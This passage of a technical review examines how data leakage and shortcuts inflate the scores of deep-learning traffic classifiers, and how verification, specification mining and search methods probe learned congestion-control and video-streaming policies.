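| YaTC | 98.2 | 36.6 | 15.5 |
| NetMamba | 97.4 | 40.7 | 8.8 |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0 | 43.7 | 29.7 |
| netFound | 71.0 | 39.9 | 1.9 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

In the last column, only the final layers learned from the labelled examples, so the score depends on what the network had learned in pretraining. Most of the published networks had learned very little from it. ET-BERT scored 97.1% on the random split even when it started from random parameters, without pretraining.

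The split may not explain the whole drop, because Zhao and colleagues also cut every class in the training set to the size of the smallest when they kept connections whole. In a related test on whole connections, ET-BERT's score rose when they restored the original class proportions.

Zhao and colleagues tested the shortcut more directly by replacing the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in the random split's test packets with random values. ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. When they randomized the training packets as well, it reached 52.2%. *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why these two results should be interpreted separately. A network trained on real values has never encountered random ones, so changing only the test data creates an unfamiliar input. In that paper's experiment, blanking the internet addresses in the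 test data alone lowered YaTC's score from 99.4 to 88.4, but blanking them in the training data too brought it back to 99.5. By the same reasoning, about 45 points of ET-BERT's 78-point fall come from losing the information, and the other 33 from the mismatch between training and test data.

### The simple models had addresses

Zhao and colleagues also trained decision-tree models on header fields that networking experts had chosen. They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines missed and false identifications into a score for each class and averages those scores, so rare websites count as much as common ones. With connections kept whole, the best tree model, LightGBM, scored 82.4 on the website task. Pcap-Encoder scored 69.2, and TrafficFormer, the best of the published networks, scored 38.9.

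Much of this lead came from internet addresses, which TrafficFormer and several of the other networks remove or randomize. Without addresses, LightGBM scored 40.6, less than two points above TrafficFormer. Removing addresses also hurt Pcap-Encoder, whose score with its pretrained part fixed fell from 63.7 to 13.0, below TrafficFormer's 24.0 under the same restriction. A website's address is a legitimate clue, but only while the site stays on the same servers.

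Deep networks did much better with several packets from each connection. On the same websites, netFound's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 90.8%, with connections kept whole in both cases. But the deep networks were much slower than the simple models, taking up to 2,048 times as long as a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to classify the same data.

Some later work, including *NetCoFi* (2026), uses the stricter split, which keeps each connection entirely in either the training data or the test data. But this removes only one kind of overlap between the two.

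### Shared devices, recordings and servers

A random split of whole connections can put connections from the same computer in both the training and test sets. Yu and colleagues compared this split with one that kept all connections opened by the same computer in one set. On ISCXVPN, a widely used dataset of application traffic, YaTC's macro-F1 fell from 78.3 with the random split to 23.2 with the split by computer. A simple linear classifier fell from 50.2 to 18.9, so YaTC's lead shrank from 28 points to 4. On USTC-TFC, a dataset of ordinary and malicious traffic, both classifiers' scores fell by about 24 points and ended almost equal. Holding out a computer can also remove much of the training data for some applications, so addresses shared between the training and test sets may not explain the whole fall.

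Yu and colleagues also varied how many of the source addresses in the test data appeared in training. ET-BERT's accuracy was 32 points higher when all of them did than when none did. After they hid addresses, ports and similar identifiers, the difference was only about 8 points. The other fields apparently still contained some information about the computer's identity.

The overlap that matters most depends on how someone collected the data. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, trained one neural network on two datasets. 5G Traffic consists of 75 recordings, each of a single application. CESNET-QUIC22 covers four weeks of traffic on a national research network. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

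| What the split kept together | 5G Traffic | CESNET-QUIC22 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond each connection | 0.992 | 0.781 |
| Each recording, or each day | 0.567 | 0.780 |
| Each server | 0.637 | 0.588 |

In the 5G Traffic dataset, the recording a sample comes from almost determines its label. A decision tree given only the recording's identifier scored 0.983 on the random split. A random forest designed in 2016 fell from 0.996 to 0.640 when no recording was divided between training and test data, so this shortcut affected a simple model as well as a deep network.

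The 0.567 result also covers some truly new conditions. Several applications have only one or two recordings, so in one split the network learned the "metaverse" category from Zepeto alone and was then tested on Roblox.

Duplicate samples are another problem. Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025) examined 12 datasets in *When Simple Model Just Works* and found that in most of them, over half the samples were redundant, with identical packet sequences. Duplicates often ended up in both the training and test sets, which helps explain why a classifier that assigns the label of the most similar training examples could match or beat more complex models.

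### Searching for shortcuts before training

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, look for shortcuts in the data without relying on any particular classifier. Their method, BiasSeeker, scores each header field $X$ by how closely it matches the label $Y$:

$$\text{AMI}(X,Y)=\frac{I(X;Y)-\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X),H(Y)\}-\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label. $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is its expected value when the labels are shuffled at random, and $H$ is the uncertainty in the field or label alone. The laptop address in the earlier example scores 1. A checksum that differs in every packet also determines every label in the dataset, but it would still do so if the labels were shuffled, so it scores 0.

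A person then decides whether each high-scoring field is a shortcut. Across 19 datasets, addresses and ports ranked high for all three kinds of task: VPN traffic, malware and encrypted applications. The researchers also compared the TCP window size, the amount of data a computer will accept, for the same applications on a stable 100 Mbps network and a lossy 10 Mbps one. The distributions differed greatly, so a classifier that uses this field may be identifying the network rather than the application.

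Hiding suspicious fields usually had a modest effect. Without addresses and ports, NetMamba's accuracy fell by 1.4 to 5.3 points on five datasets and by 10.3 on a ransomware dataset. Without sequence and acknowledgement numbers, it changed by less than 2.5 points on five of the six datasets. This is consistent with the large effect that Zhao and colleagues found, because Wang and colleagues kept connections whole, so a sequence number could no longer link a test packet to training packets from the same connection.

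They also write that hiding addresses or server names consistently reduced accuracy, but replacing server names with zeros slightly raised NetMamba's accuracy on three of the six datasets. Each test used training and test data from the same dataset, so the results do not show whether hiding a field helps on a new network.

### A hidden weakness and a change in conditions

The failures in video streaming and congestion control appeared when conditions changed, but a leak between training and test data hides a weakness that is there from the start. When Zhao and colleagues put all of a connection's packets in either the training set or the test set, the websites, network and encryption stayed the same. ET-BERT had never been able to identify most single packets from new connections, and the random split had concealed this. An operator who deployed it because of its 97% score would have seen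 poor results on the first day, even on the network that supplied the training data.

A classifier with an honest test score can still fail when conditions change. Akbari and colleagues tested this with traffic that two teams had independently collected in October 2021, one on a Czech network and one on a network of the operator Orange in another country. They matched the input formats and selected the same 25 services in both. The classifiers trained on the Czech data:

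| Classifier | Accuracy on Czech network | Accuracy on Orange network |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (deep network) | 90.9% | 27.7% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 93.1% | 23.1% |
| Most similar training example | 87.0% | 24.4% |

Training on the last days' traffic could not have helped much, because both datasets came from the same month. With better scaling of its inputs, the transformer reached 35% on Orange's network. The decision trees did best on the familiar network but did worse than the transformer on the new one, so their simplicity did not make them robust. The server-name rule is right by definition wherever the name is visible, because both teams took their labels from server names.

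The same study shows that a design can work well on one kind of data and less well on another. DFattack, a deep network for identifying websites visited through the anonymity service Tor, scored 98% on the dataset from its original paper and 71% on Orange's, after retraining on each. It needs about 200 packets to do well, and three quarters of Orange's connections had fewer than 50. It scored 64% on its original dataset when limited to 50 packets per visit.

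### A change in encryption

Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Colossus with Feet of Clay*, studied a change in how browsers and servers exchange data to agree on a secret key at the start of a TLS connection. A new hybrid method adds protection against future quantum computers, which increases the browser's contribution from 32 to 1,216 bytes and the server's from 32 to 1,120. Of 2,060 popular websites the researchers checked, 50.3% already used the hybrid method.

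They loaded 195 websites 120 times with each method by changing one setting in the Firefox browser, and kept all the traffic from a visit on the same side of the split. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Classifier | Trained and tested on old | Trained and tested on hybrid | Trained on old, tested on hybrid | Trained on hybrid, tested on old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUMUL | 77.3 | 76.6 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
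| DF | 58.6 | 59.0 | 37.3 | 49.2 |
| Tik-Tok | 56.8 | 57.4 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| ET-BERT | 93.2 | 93.3 | 62.6 | 60.4 |
| YaTC | 100.0 | 99.9 | 35.8 | 97.1 |

A classifier trained on the new method recognized the websites as well as before, so the loss is clearly a failure on unfamiliar inputs, caused by the mismatch between training and use. CUMUL, the only classifier in the table that is not a deep network, uses hand-designed measurements, including the running total of data sent. It lost three quarters of its accuracy, a larger share than any of the deep networks lost. A rule that reads the server's name would not depend on key size, as long as it could reassemble the longer opening message.

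YaTC's figures may be unreliable. Its perfect score on 195 websites is a reason to check whether it relies on a shortcut. When Li and colleagues trained it on old traffic and tested it on a mixture with 80% hybrid visits, it scored 72.5%. A fixed classifier that judges each visit separately should score close to the weighted average of its scores on the two kinds of visit, which is $0.2\times100+0.8\times35.8$, or about 49%. They take the result as a sign that mixtures can behave unexpectedly, but more likely, something else differed between the tests.

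### The case for pretraining

Liu and colleagues accept that the encrypted bytes contain almost nothing to learn from, but argue that pretraining can still work if it makes better use of the bytes that TLS leaves readable, such as parts of the opening messages. One flaw in ET-BERT's pretraining is that it reads bytes in overlapping pairs, so the bytes a, b, c and d become ab, bc and cd. If pretraining hides bc, both bytes are still visible in the neighbouring pairs, and the network can copy them without learning how bytes relate.

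Their own system, AlignTraffic, combines two networks that learn to predict individual bytes and then trains them to produce matching descriptions of the same traffic. The researchers kept connections whole and hid addresses and ports. They compared its macro-F1 with that of the best of three decision-tree methods:

| Task | AlignTraffic | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, five packets | 89.2 | 58.5 |
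| Applications, five packets | 83.9 | 69.1 |
| Applications, one packet | 74.3 | 68.4 |
| Applications through a VPN, one packet | 83.4 | 59.4 |
| Websites, one packet | 25.0 | 63.7 |

The abstract's claim that AlignTraffic beats simple models by 6 to 31 points covers the first four rows. The last row is a serious exception, and its task is close to the one on which Zhao and colleagues found the largest collapse. The 31-point lead also shrinks to 12 points in plain accuracy, 90.4% to 78.1%, so much of AlignTraffic's advantage on that task lies in the classes that the trees handled worst.

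Liu and colleagues scrambled the contents of some packets to test which ones AlignTraffic relies on. When they scrambled the first of the five packets, which contains the server's readable opening message, accuracy on the website task fell from 90.4% to 61.1%. Scrambling the other four lowered it only to 89.0%. AlignTraffic therefore relies heavily on the opening message. The hybrid key exchange enlarges that message by 1,088 bytes, which could greatly reduce AlignTraffic's accuracy.

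Keeping each connection whole when splitting the data still leaves computers shared between the training and test sets, which Yu and colleagues found to matter on similar application data. A test across regions partly addresses this concern. The researchers trained AlignTraffic on private industrial traffic from one region and tested it without retraining in two Chinese cities. It scored 96.1 in Beijing and 88.7 in Xi'an, compared with 95.4 and 84.0 for an existing industrial classifier. Its lead was larger in Xi'an, where both systems did worse. AlignTraffic took 63 milliseconds per classification in an offline test, about three and a half times as long as ET-BERT.

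## Mathematical verification and automatic search for failing inputs

Verification covers every input in a stated range, whereas trials, benchmarks and data audits cover only inputs that somebody collected or generated. It either proves that a policy obeys a property throughout the range or produces an input on which the policy violates it. Automatic search can also find failing inputs, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are none. Neither method shows how often failing inputs will occur in use.

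### A proof and a counterexample

Take the property "if delay keeps rising, do not speed up" in congestion control. Suppose a tiny neural network receives $g_1$ and $g_2$, the increases in delay over the last two intervals in milliseconds, with $g_2$ the more recent. It has two ReLU units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and its output $y$ is the change in sending rate in Mbps:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(g_1+g_2),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(g_2-g_1-4),\qquad y=3h_2-h_1$$

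An engineer gives a solver the network, a range of inputs and the opposite of the property, $y>0$. The solver searches the range for an input that makes $y$ positive. If both increases lie between 1 and 5 milliseconds, $g_2-g_1$ cannot exceed 4, so $h_2$ is always 0 and $y=-(g_1+g_2)$, which is at most −2. The network therefore slows down for every input in this range, and the property holds.

If the range widens to 1–10 milliseconds, $h_2$ can switch on, so the solver has two cases to check. When $h_2$ is off, $y$ is still at most −2. When $h_2$ is on, $y=2g_2-4g_1-12$, which reaches 4 when $g_1=1$ and $g_2=10$. The solver returns this counterexample, in which delay rises by 1 millisecond and then by 10, and the network speeds up by 4 Mbps.

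The failing inputs fill about 1% of the wider range, but the solver's answer does not depend on how often they occur in practice. They could make up far more than 1% of the policy's inputs on a link where delay often jumps suddenly, and they might never occur on a link where delay changes gradually.

Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so a network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ cases to check. Twenty units give about a million cases. The network in Orca, a learned congestion-control policy, has 512 similar units. Solvers can rule out many cases together, but Amir and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

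### Keeping the networks that agree

A property requires someone to say what correct behaviour is. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, avoided this by comparing networks with one another. Their method, which they extended in 2024, works as follows:

1. They train many copies of a network with different random seeds and keep those that do well under the training conditions.
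2. They specify a wider range of inputs that the policy might meet in use.
3. For each pair of networks, a solver finds the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in that range. It repeatedly asks whether the outputs can differ by at least $\alpha$, raising $\alpha$ after a yes and lowering it after a no.
4. Each network's score is its average largest difference from the others. They discard the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculate, and repeat until the remaining scores are nearly equal.

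Their main test used Aurora, a congestion-control policy from 2019. Aurora takes three statistics for each of the last ten intervals and outputs a change in sending rate. In training, one sender used one link and started at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's bandwidth. The wider range represented a link with a small buffer and a starting rate of up to eight times the bandwidth, a combination that can cause extreme packet loss.

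The researchers trained more than 100 copies and kept 16 that scored well under familiar conditions. Only seven of the 16 did well in simulations of the new conditions. The method first removed the four worst networks, then the other five bad ones and four good ones, leaving three good networks.

Three networks picked at random from the 16 would all be good about 6% of the time. The method also left only good networks in two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley. Random picks of the same sizes would contain only good networks in all three tests about once in 5,000 attempts, so disagreement helps predict how well a network will generalise.

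The benefit of an exact solver is less clear for Aurora. Amir and colleagues also tried a gradient search, which moves step by step towards larger differences but may miss the largest. It found the same difference as the solver for 104 of the 120 pairs. With this search, only good networks remained under two of three removal criteria, including the one that discards a quarter of the networks each time. In the pole task, however, bad networks survived under all three.

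The theory that good networks agree also has mixed support. Among the discarded Aurora networks, the average largest difference between two good ones was 79% of that between two bad ones, so the good ones disagreed almost as much. The method assumes that a problem has one right solution, which may not be true of video streaming. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that every copy shares, such as one caused by a simulator that never varied some condition. The researchers compared Aurora networks only with one another, so the survivors might still do worse than a hand-written rule.

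### Where the properties come from

Engineers usually write properties by hand, and mostly for extreme cases. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe an early success in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*. In 2021, researchers found that Aurora could keep lowering its sending rate to the minimum and stay there despite excellent network conditions. But such properties apply to few situations. When adapted for video streaming, the 2021 properties covered only 1% of the decisions BBA made on test recordings and 7% of those made by model predictive control (MPC).

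Chaudhary and colleagues built SpecTRA, which derives properties from the rules that neural networks are meant to replace. For Pensieve, they recorded the decisions of BBA and MPC on Pensieve's training networks. SpecTRA divides the possible buffer levels and recent download times into small regions. It keeps the regions that have enough decisions from both rules and at least one bitrate that neither rule chose, then merges neighbouring regions. Within each merged region, a policy must pick a bitrate that one of the rules picked there.

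One property applies when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video and the last three downloads each took several seconds. The policy must then choose 300 or 750 kbps, the two lowest bitrates. SpecTRA produced 30 properties for Pensieve in less than 30 seconds. A solver then had ten minutes to check each one on three sizes of network:

| Pensieve network | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer in time | Covered test decisions that obeyed |
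|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 20 | 5 | 99% |
| Original size | 2 | 22 | 6 | 97% |
| Large | 1 | 28 | 1 | 98% |

The original-size network violated 22 of the 30 properties for at least one input in their ranges. Such failures were rare on the test recordings, where the network satisfied the properties in 97% of the decisions they covered. MPC satisfied them in only 87% of its covered decisions, although the properties came partly from MPC's behaviour on the training recordings.

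Some of the counterexamples may also be impossible in practice, because the solver could set Pensieve's other inputs, such as past throughput, to any values in their recorded ranges. For example, it could combine a 4-megabit chunk that took 4 seconds to download with a throughput of 5 Mbps, although the actual throughput would be 1 Mbps. Other failures look like real mistakes. With one chunk in the buffer and a slow previous download, the large network chose the highest bitrate, 4300 kbps, where BBA would choose 300 kbps.

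SpecTRA used BBR and Cubic to derive a single property for Aurora, that the sending rate must change, up or down, under a broad range of conditions. This requirement is weak, yet the solver ran out of time on all three versions of Aurora. A policy can also fail a property based on rules by making a better choice than either rule, so Chaudhary and colleagues treat these properties as guidance rather than strict requirements.

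### Using the property during training

*Canopy* (2024) makes verification part of training, since a failed check on a finished network doesn't repair it. An earlier version, C3, modified Orca by training it on a two-part property. The congestion window must not grow if recent queuing delays have all been above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it must not shrink if they have all been below 0.25.

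C3 checks the property by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers, which is faster than using an exact solver but less precise. In the tiny network above, if both increases in delay lie between 1 and 6 milliseconds, $h_1$ lies between 2 and 12 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most $3\times1-2=1$. This bound doesn't prove that the network never speeds up, although it never does in this range. The bound is loose because the largest $h_2$ and the smallest $h_1$ cannot occur together.

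Splitting the range of $g_2$ at 3.5 gives a bound of −2 for the lower half and −1.5 for the upper half, which together prove the property. More pieces give tighter bounds but take longer to check. C3 used five pieces in training and 50 in testing, and even five slowed training to about a fifth of Orca's speed.

The training reward combines Orca's usual reward $R$ with a score from the check:

$$(1-\lambda)R+\lambda R_{\text{verifier}}$$

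The score $R_{\text{verifier}}$ is based on the share of the output range that obeys the property. For example, if the window must not grow but could change by anything from −6 to +2 packets, the share is $6/8=0.75$, so the policy earns some reward for partial progress. The main tests used a weight $\lambda$ of 0.25.

On emulated links, C3 proved the high-delay part of the property at 50–66% of time steps, 2.2 to 3.6 times as often as Orca. That part may also have held at the other steps, because the bounds can be too loose to prove it. Each proof varies only the delay and keeps the other inputs at their current values, so it doesn't cover every situation the policy might meet.

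C3 was trained with buffers of 2 BDP and tested with buffers of 1 and 5 BDP, so the tests give some evidence about unfamiliar conditions. With the smaller buffer, C3's average delay was 31–38% lower than Orca's, and it used slightly more of the bandwidth. With the larger buffer, its 95th-percentile delay was 29–78% lower than Orca's, but it used 7.5% less bandwidth on highly variable links. In most comparisons with BBR, C3 had 12–37% less delay and used 92–98% as much bandwidth.

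*Canopy* also gives direct evidence that training for good average performance can make a policy less safe. As Orca trained, its ordinary reward rose while its score for satisfying the property fell.

### Converting a network into a decision tree

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the neural network with a decision tree, which is easier to inspect. Its tool, Metis, trains the tree to imitate the network. When the tree's choices lead away from the network's usual path, the network takes over and supplies more examples. Metis also gives extra weight to situations where a bad choice would do serious harm, such as downloading a huge chunk when the buffer is nearly empty. It then prunes the tree to a manageable size.

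A tree with 200 leaves (endpoints) had an average QoE within 0.6% of that of Pensieve's neural network. The tests used the usual recordings of American broadband and Norwegian mobile networks, so this result covers fairly familiar conditions.

The tree also reproduced one of Pensieve's mistakes. On a steady 3000 kbps link, the best choice is always the 2850 kbps version, which BBA and RobustMPC both chose. Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time and kept switching between 1850 and 4300 kbps, as did the tree. The tree was easier to correct, though. Meng and colleagues gave it more examples of the rarely chosen bitrates, which raised its average QoE to about 1% above Pensieve's without retraining the network.

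Outside the training data, the tree may behave differently from the network. A tree compares inputs with thresholds, so its output stays constant beyond the last threshold. If its highest throughput threshold is 4 Mbps, it gives the same answer for 5 and 500 Mbps when the other inputs are the same. A ReLU network's outputs continue along straight lines. The tree might do better or worse than the network on a very fast link, and their close match on familiar recordings doesn't show which. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that how well these trees generalise needs more investigation.

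An engineer can check a property on each of the tree's 200 leaves, but the resulting proof applies only to the tree. To benefit from the proof, an operator has to run the tree in place of the neural network, much as Facebook ran a fitted formula.

### A proof that rules can starve a flow

Mathematical analysis has also exposed failures in hand-written rules. *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, 2022) proves that two flows using the same rule can end up with extremely unequal shares of a link, so that one starves. The proof applies to rules that keep delay within limits and, on a steady link, settle into a narrow range of delays.

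This happens because these rules use delay to signal how fast each flow should send. They have to work at both very slow and very fast rates, so a small range of delays must represent a huge range of rates. Suppose a simplified rule makes a flow send at $100/d$ Mbps when it measures a queuing delay of $d$ milliseconds. Two flows sharing a 110 Mbps link would then each get 55 Mbps, with a queuing delay of about 1.8 milliseconds.

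Now suppose one flow's acknowledgements arrive 9 milliseconds late for a reason unrelated to congestion, such as a Wi-Fi device that sends them in batches. The flow can't distinguish this delay from queuing delay. The link settles at a true queuing delay of 1 millisecond, where the unaffected flow sends at 100 Mbps, while the other flow measures a delay of 10 milliseconds and sends at 10 Mbps.

The theorem applies when delay unrelated to congestion varies by more than twice the range of queuing delay that the rule settles into. If queuing delay settles between 10 and 12 milliseconds, a variation of more than 4 milliseconds is enough. Some pattern of delays then gives one flow an arbitrarily small share compared with the other. UT Austin's *"Solving" Congestion Control* says starvation happens on common internet paths, but the proof does not show how often the damaging patterns occur.

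In *FRCC*, Agarwal, Arun and Seshan list BBR, Copa and Reno among the rules that starve flows when delay is irregular. A learned policy that uses delay in the same way as these hand-written rules would presumably have the same weakness. Signals other than delay cause similar trouble. Reno's throughput, for example, is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss rate, so a flow with 100 times the loss rate gets a tenth of the throughput.

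There may be ways around the problem. Arun (2022), in *Congestion control algorithms are not fair*, notes that the proof does not cover rules that limit delay without settling into a narrow range, though he knew of none that had been built. According to MIT EECS's *Researchers discover major roadblock in alleviating network congestion*, allowing larger variations in delay could prevent starvation in some networks. FRCC, presented in 2026, is the first congestion-control rule with a proven limit on unfairness. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2026) separately found that designers must trade off fairness, resistance to errors in the signals, the amount of congestion and the range of link speeds a rule supports.

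### Searching for a rule's worst inputs

Proofs like this take a lot of mathematical work, and many practical questions involve software too complicated to describe in equations. An automatic search needs only a way to run the software and score the result. In *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built HarmGen to find network settings where different congestion-control methods interact badly. It uses a genetic algorithm, which produces new settings by combining and altering the most harmful ones found so far.

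With 300 experiments, HarmGen found more harmful settings than random search or hill climbing did with the same number. The harm was similar to the worst found in a systematic sweep of 3,500 settings. This makes it practical to look for failures that a fixed list of test scenarios would miss. But a genetic algorithm can overlook a worse setting, and because the search favours harmful settings, their share of its results doesn't measure their share on the internet.

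MetaOpt, which Namyar, Arzani and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a solver to look for inputs on which a rule falls furthest short of the best possible result:

$$\max_{I}\;\left[\text{Best}(I)-\text{Rule}(I)\right]$$

Here $I$ is an input, such as a set of traffic demands.

A small example shows what such a search can reveal. Suppose a rule sends every demand of up to 50 Mbps along its shortest path and then fits in as much of the larger demands as it can. Links A–B and B–C each carry 100 Mbps, and a longer route from A to C carries 50. The demands are 50 Mbps from A to C, 100 from A to B and 100 from B to C. The rule sends the small demand through B, which leaves 50 Mbps for each large one, so it delivers 150 Mbps in total. Sending the small demand along the longer route would deliver all 250.

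The example also suggests a repair, checking whether larger demands already need a short path. With a neural network, an engineer can rarely trace a failing input to one line to change.

### Why short rules are easier to analyse

An engineer can check BBA at every buffer level by looking at three line segments, none of which slopes downwards. A comparable check on Pensieve involves many inputs and hundreds of units, and the solver often ran out of time when checking SpecTRA's properties.

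A single proof can also cover many hand-written rules. Arun and colleagues' theorem depends only on how a rule's delay behaves, so it applies to a class of designs, including ones nobody has written yet. A proof about a neural network usually covers one set of trained parameters, so an engineer has to repeat the check after every retraining.

Short rules are also simple enough that software can design them and prove their properties at the same time. CCmatic, a tool described by UT Austin, produced the first congestion-control rule that can limit losses to a constant number of packets per round trip on many real-world paths.

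Even a short formula can produce complicated behaviour when several copies of it share a network. SpecTRA and C3 check properties of one decision at a time. Starvation results from a long series of decisions by two flows and the delays between them, and proving anything about it requires a mathematical model of the network as well as the rule. Researchers have worked on congestion control since the 1980s, according to MIT EECS, but the starvation proof appeared only in 2022.
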